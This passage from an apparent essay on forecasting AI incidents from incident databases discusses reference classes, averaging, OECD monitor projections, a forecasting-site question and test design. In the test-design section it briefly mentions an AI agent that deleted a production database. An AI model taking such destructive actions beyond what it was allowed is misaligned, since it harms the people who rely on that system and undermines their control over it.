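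Ideally, the analyst would choose $m$ from the data by checking how much the narrow classes differ. In the invented records, the three models have recurrence rates of 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. These rates vary less than one would expect from chance alone, so there is no reason to treat the models separately, and a large $m$ makes sense. The three mechanisms differ more, with rates of 3/4, 1/4 and 0, which suggests a small $m$. With so few records, either pattern could be a coincidence, but on a large store this check would help show which headings are worth using for forecasts.

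Pooling would also use SORT's partial matches. If a question about teenagers returns three full matches and 40 similar cases among adults, the analyst could treat the adult cases as the broad class instead of dropping them or counting them as full matches.

Missing labels can make a narrow class misleading as well as small. Mengesha and colleagues examined whether cyberattacks that use AI were causing more data breaches at large financial firms. Verizon's annual reports showed breaches at these firms falling from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. A forecaster could therefore have predicted a fall or a rise, depending on the class. But Verizon did not know the firm's size in 648 of the 927 breaches in the first year and 892 of the 1,300 in the second. The apparent fall among large firms could easily come from changes in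 who supplied the data and which records had a size label, and the researchers left the trend unclassified.

Another option is to average the estimates from several classes. Measured by expected squared error, the average is never worse than an estimate picked at random, and it is better whenever the estimates differ. The three estimates from the invented records average 47 per cent. If the true rate were 50 per cent, the average would miss by 3 points, while the separate estimates would miss by 25, 10 and 25. If the true rate were 75 per cent, however, the average would miss by 28 points and the mechanism class's estimate would be exactly right. Averaging is therefore sensible only for an evaluator who has no idea which class is best.

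Nobody appears to have tested whether averaging improves forecasts of AI incidents. Researchers could do this fairly simply by hiding the latest year of records, forecasting it from the model, harm and mechanism classes separately, and comparing the accuracy of those forecasts with that of their average.

### How people forecast AI incidents

Published forecasts mostly use whatever classes the trackers provide. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) took the OECD monitor's counts of incidents and hazards from January 2018 to October 2024 and projected them to 2030. It used exponential smoothing, which extends a series forward and gives recent months more weight. In the worst of its three scenarios, incidents could exceed 2,500 a month by 2030, while in the best, strong regulation brings the number below its current level. The paper also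 makes separate projections for principles such as privacy, robustness and fairness.

This is a forecast of what the monitor will record, which depends on all three factors in the formula above. It also depends on duplicates, since the 85 matches for self-harm in the same monitor covered four individual cases. If duplicates increase with press coverage, the projection will include that increase. The paper advises national supervisors to adapt the global figures to their own jurisdictions, which requires a narrower class and reliable location labels for each incident.

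The drug company Roche asked a narrower question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2026). It asked how many incidents and hazards the OECD monitor would show for "Healthcare, drugs, and biotechnology" from February to May 2026. The question listed counts of 59 for the same months of 2024 and 103 for 2025. The monitor's industry filter defines the reference class, and forecasters have to predict how its software will apply the label.

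Three simple rules give very different answers:

| Rule | Forecast | Crowd's probability for that range |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as in 2025 | 103 | 7% (75 to 104) |
| Same increase as the year before | 147 | 18.5% (135 to 164) |
| Same percentage growth | 180 | 2% (165 or more) |

Soon after the question opened, the crowd gave a 72.5 per cent probability to the range 105 to 134, which none of the rules picks. Most forecasters evidently expected growth, but less than in the previous year. They didn't need to know the exposure, because the question was only about the monitor's count. A hospital that wanted to know whether its own diagnostic software was becoming riskier could not use the answer without knowing how many hospitals use such software.

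*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) goes further and tries to model the separate parts of the count. It starts from 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, with a language model's labels from the MIT taxonomies, and adds three kinds of information:

- **Exposure.** For driverless cars, the model uses the miles that companies report to California's motor vehicle department. For deepfakes, it uses the number of GitHub users who have starred the main open-source tools, with older stars counting for less.
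- **Delay.** Many incidents enter a database weeks or months after they happen, so the latest months always look too quiet. The model estimates the usual delay and scales up recent counts. If a database normally receives 60 per cent of its cases within three months, for example, 30 cases after three months suggest about 50 in the end.
- **Attention.** Google search trends help to separate a real rise in risk from a burst of publicity.

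The mileage is a good measure of exposure, but the stars are a weak one because giving a star takes no effort and many people who make deepfakes use commercial apps. The correction for attention can also introduce error, because a serious incident makes people search for news about it. A model that attributes the whole rise in reports to publicity could therefore remove part of a real increase in harm.

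### Forecasting and test design

Most of these difficulties do not affect someone looking for things to test. Similarly, the FAA advises against using its aviation reports for distributions or trends, but considers them "very effective for identifying hazards" and the events that precede accidents. A tester who reads about one agent that deleted a production database can write a test for that behaviour without knowing how often it happens.

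A poor search also tends to harm the forecaster more than the tester. Suppose a store holds five records of some failure and a search has an even chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The forecaster will count only about half of them. The tester has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one, which may be enough. The forecaster can still measure the trend if the search misses half the records every year.

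A systematic gap reverses this. If an index files all five records under headings the tester never opens, the tester finds nothing and writes no test. The forecaster may be no worse off if the gap stays the same from year to year and other sources can supply the level. For test design, it therefore matters more that the results include at least one record of each kind of failure than that they are complete or in proportion.

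The distinction is not absolute, because testers have limited time and money. A team that has found 200 kinds of failure but can test for only 20 needs some idea of which are likely and which would do the most harm. A rough ranking is often enough, and the team can reasonably put a rare but catastrophic failure ahead of a common but minor one.

Tests can also supply the denominator that the records lack, because a tester who turns a retrieved case into a test can run it a thousand times and count the failures. Anthropic did something similar when it rebuilt one of its security incidents as a simulation and compared its models' failure rates. Such a rate applies only to the test's conditions, so a forecaster must also estimate how often those conditions arise in ordinary use. If agents make 10 million runs a year, one run in 50,000 resembles the test, and the agent fails the test 30 per cent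 of the time, one would expect about 60 failures a year. The one-in-50,000 figure has to come from usage logs, which usually only the developer or the operator has.
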